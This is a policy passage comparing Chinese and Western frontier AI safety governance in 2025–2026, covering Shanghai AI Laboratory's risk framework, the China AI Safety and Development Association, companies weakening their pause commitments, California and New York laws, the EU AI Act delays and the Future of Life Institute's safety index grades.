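Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published the most detailed Chinese risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" that trigger stronger safeguards and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. The two institutions also published an analysis of Chinese and foreign models alongside it, and the laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This work shows that Chinese researchers can do this kind of testing and publish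 the results, but the framework does not bind commercial developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Companies appear to have done more in 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter from September and October report a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's curbs on the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. A staged release lets the developer find problems while few people have access. Moonshot was not one of the original 17 signatories, but a company may have commercial or legal reasons to limit dangerous uses whether or not it has made a pledge.

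These steps came as models were becoming riskier. Concordia AI, which monitors frontier models, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. A company could therefore add safeguards and still release a model more dangerous than its previous one.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

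The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It started in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. Elmgren and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University as its hub and CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among its members. Its Chinese name uses the word "network", which is more accurate than "association".

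Its influential leaders include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. An official of the economic planning agency has publicly confirmed that the government backs it. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. This is close to the Seoul commitments and stronger than anything in the four declarations.

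But in October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It was not set up to test models or do much research itself, although its members test models separately. Elmgren and colleagues conclude that it mainly represented China in international discussions. At the 2025 World AI Conference it hosted the meeting where the revised company commitments were presented.

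A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) gives a more hopeful view of the association's wider importance and argues that it shows how ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. The Chinese company commitments are a good example, since they adapt much of the Seoul text. They also show the limits of this process, because they omit the promise not to release a dangerous model.

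The association's leaders may have more effect through technical standards. In 2026 TC260 set up a new AI safety group led by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with CAICT's Wei Kai among the vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Both men are leaders of CnAISDA. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for early preparation for frontier risks and for exploring international recognition of test results. TC260's priorities for the year included the safety of agents and guardrails. If the group writes the thresholds from CnAISDA's founding document into a standard that regulators enforce, the association will have had much more influence than one would expect from its budget.

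### Western governments and companies

Western companies have a better record of publishing safety frameworks, but the frameworks are poor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks, and gave them low scores. The researchers found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to determine later whether it had complied. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since their criteria draw on industries with decades of experience in managing risk.

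Some companies have also retreated from their clearest promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying it was difficult to act alone while competitors continued. This concern is serious, because a pause by one company might let a less careful one take the lead, but Anthropic faced just as much competition when it made the promise. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text Anthropic signed, which requires companies not to develop a model whose risks they cannot keep within their thresholds.

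Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or removed promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Most Chinese companies have not done so, but only because they never made such a promise.

Western governments have gone further than China in making frontier safety a legal duty. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Such fines are small for such large companies, so the duty to publish may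 influence them more.

The United States has no comparable federal law. It relies largely on voluntary testing and research with companies, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the main contact. Its export controls are compulsory, but they do not set testing requirements for models released domestically. China has also introduced AI export controls, but Concordia AI judged in October 2026 that they would not end the release of open models.

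The EU has kept its duties for the most capable models but delayed other parts of its AI Act. The European Commission first proposed tying the dates for high-risk uses to the readiness of technical standards, but the amendment of July 2026 set fixed later dates. Job applicants, for example, will wait longer for protection from biased hiring software. Developers of frontier models must still test for weapons risks, so the delay is a smaller retreat than the companies' changes to their pause promises.

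In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4, which allows a rough comparison across countries. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek failed, as did America's xAI and France's Mistral, both of which signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba ranked above all three.

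The index combines technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would get a low grade. DeepSeek's unpublished evaluations could be careful or inadequate, and nobody outside the company can tell which until it releases them or a regulator demands to see them.
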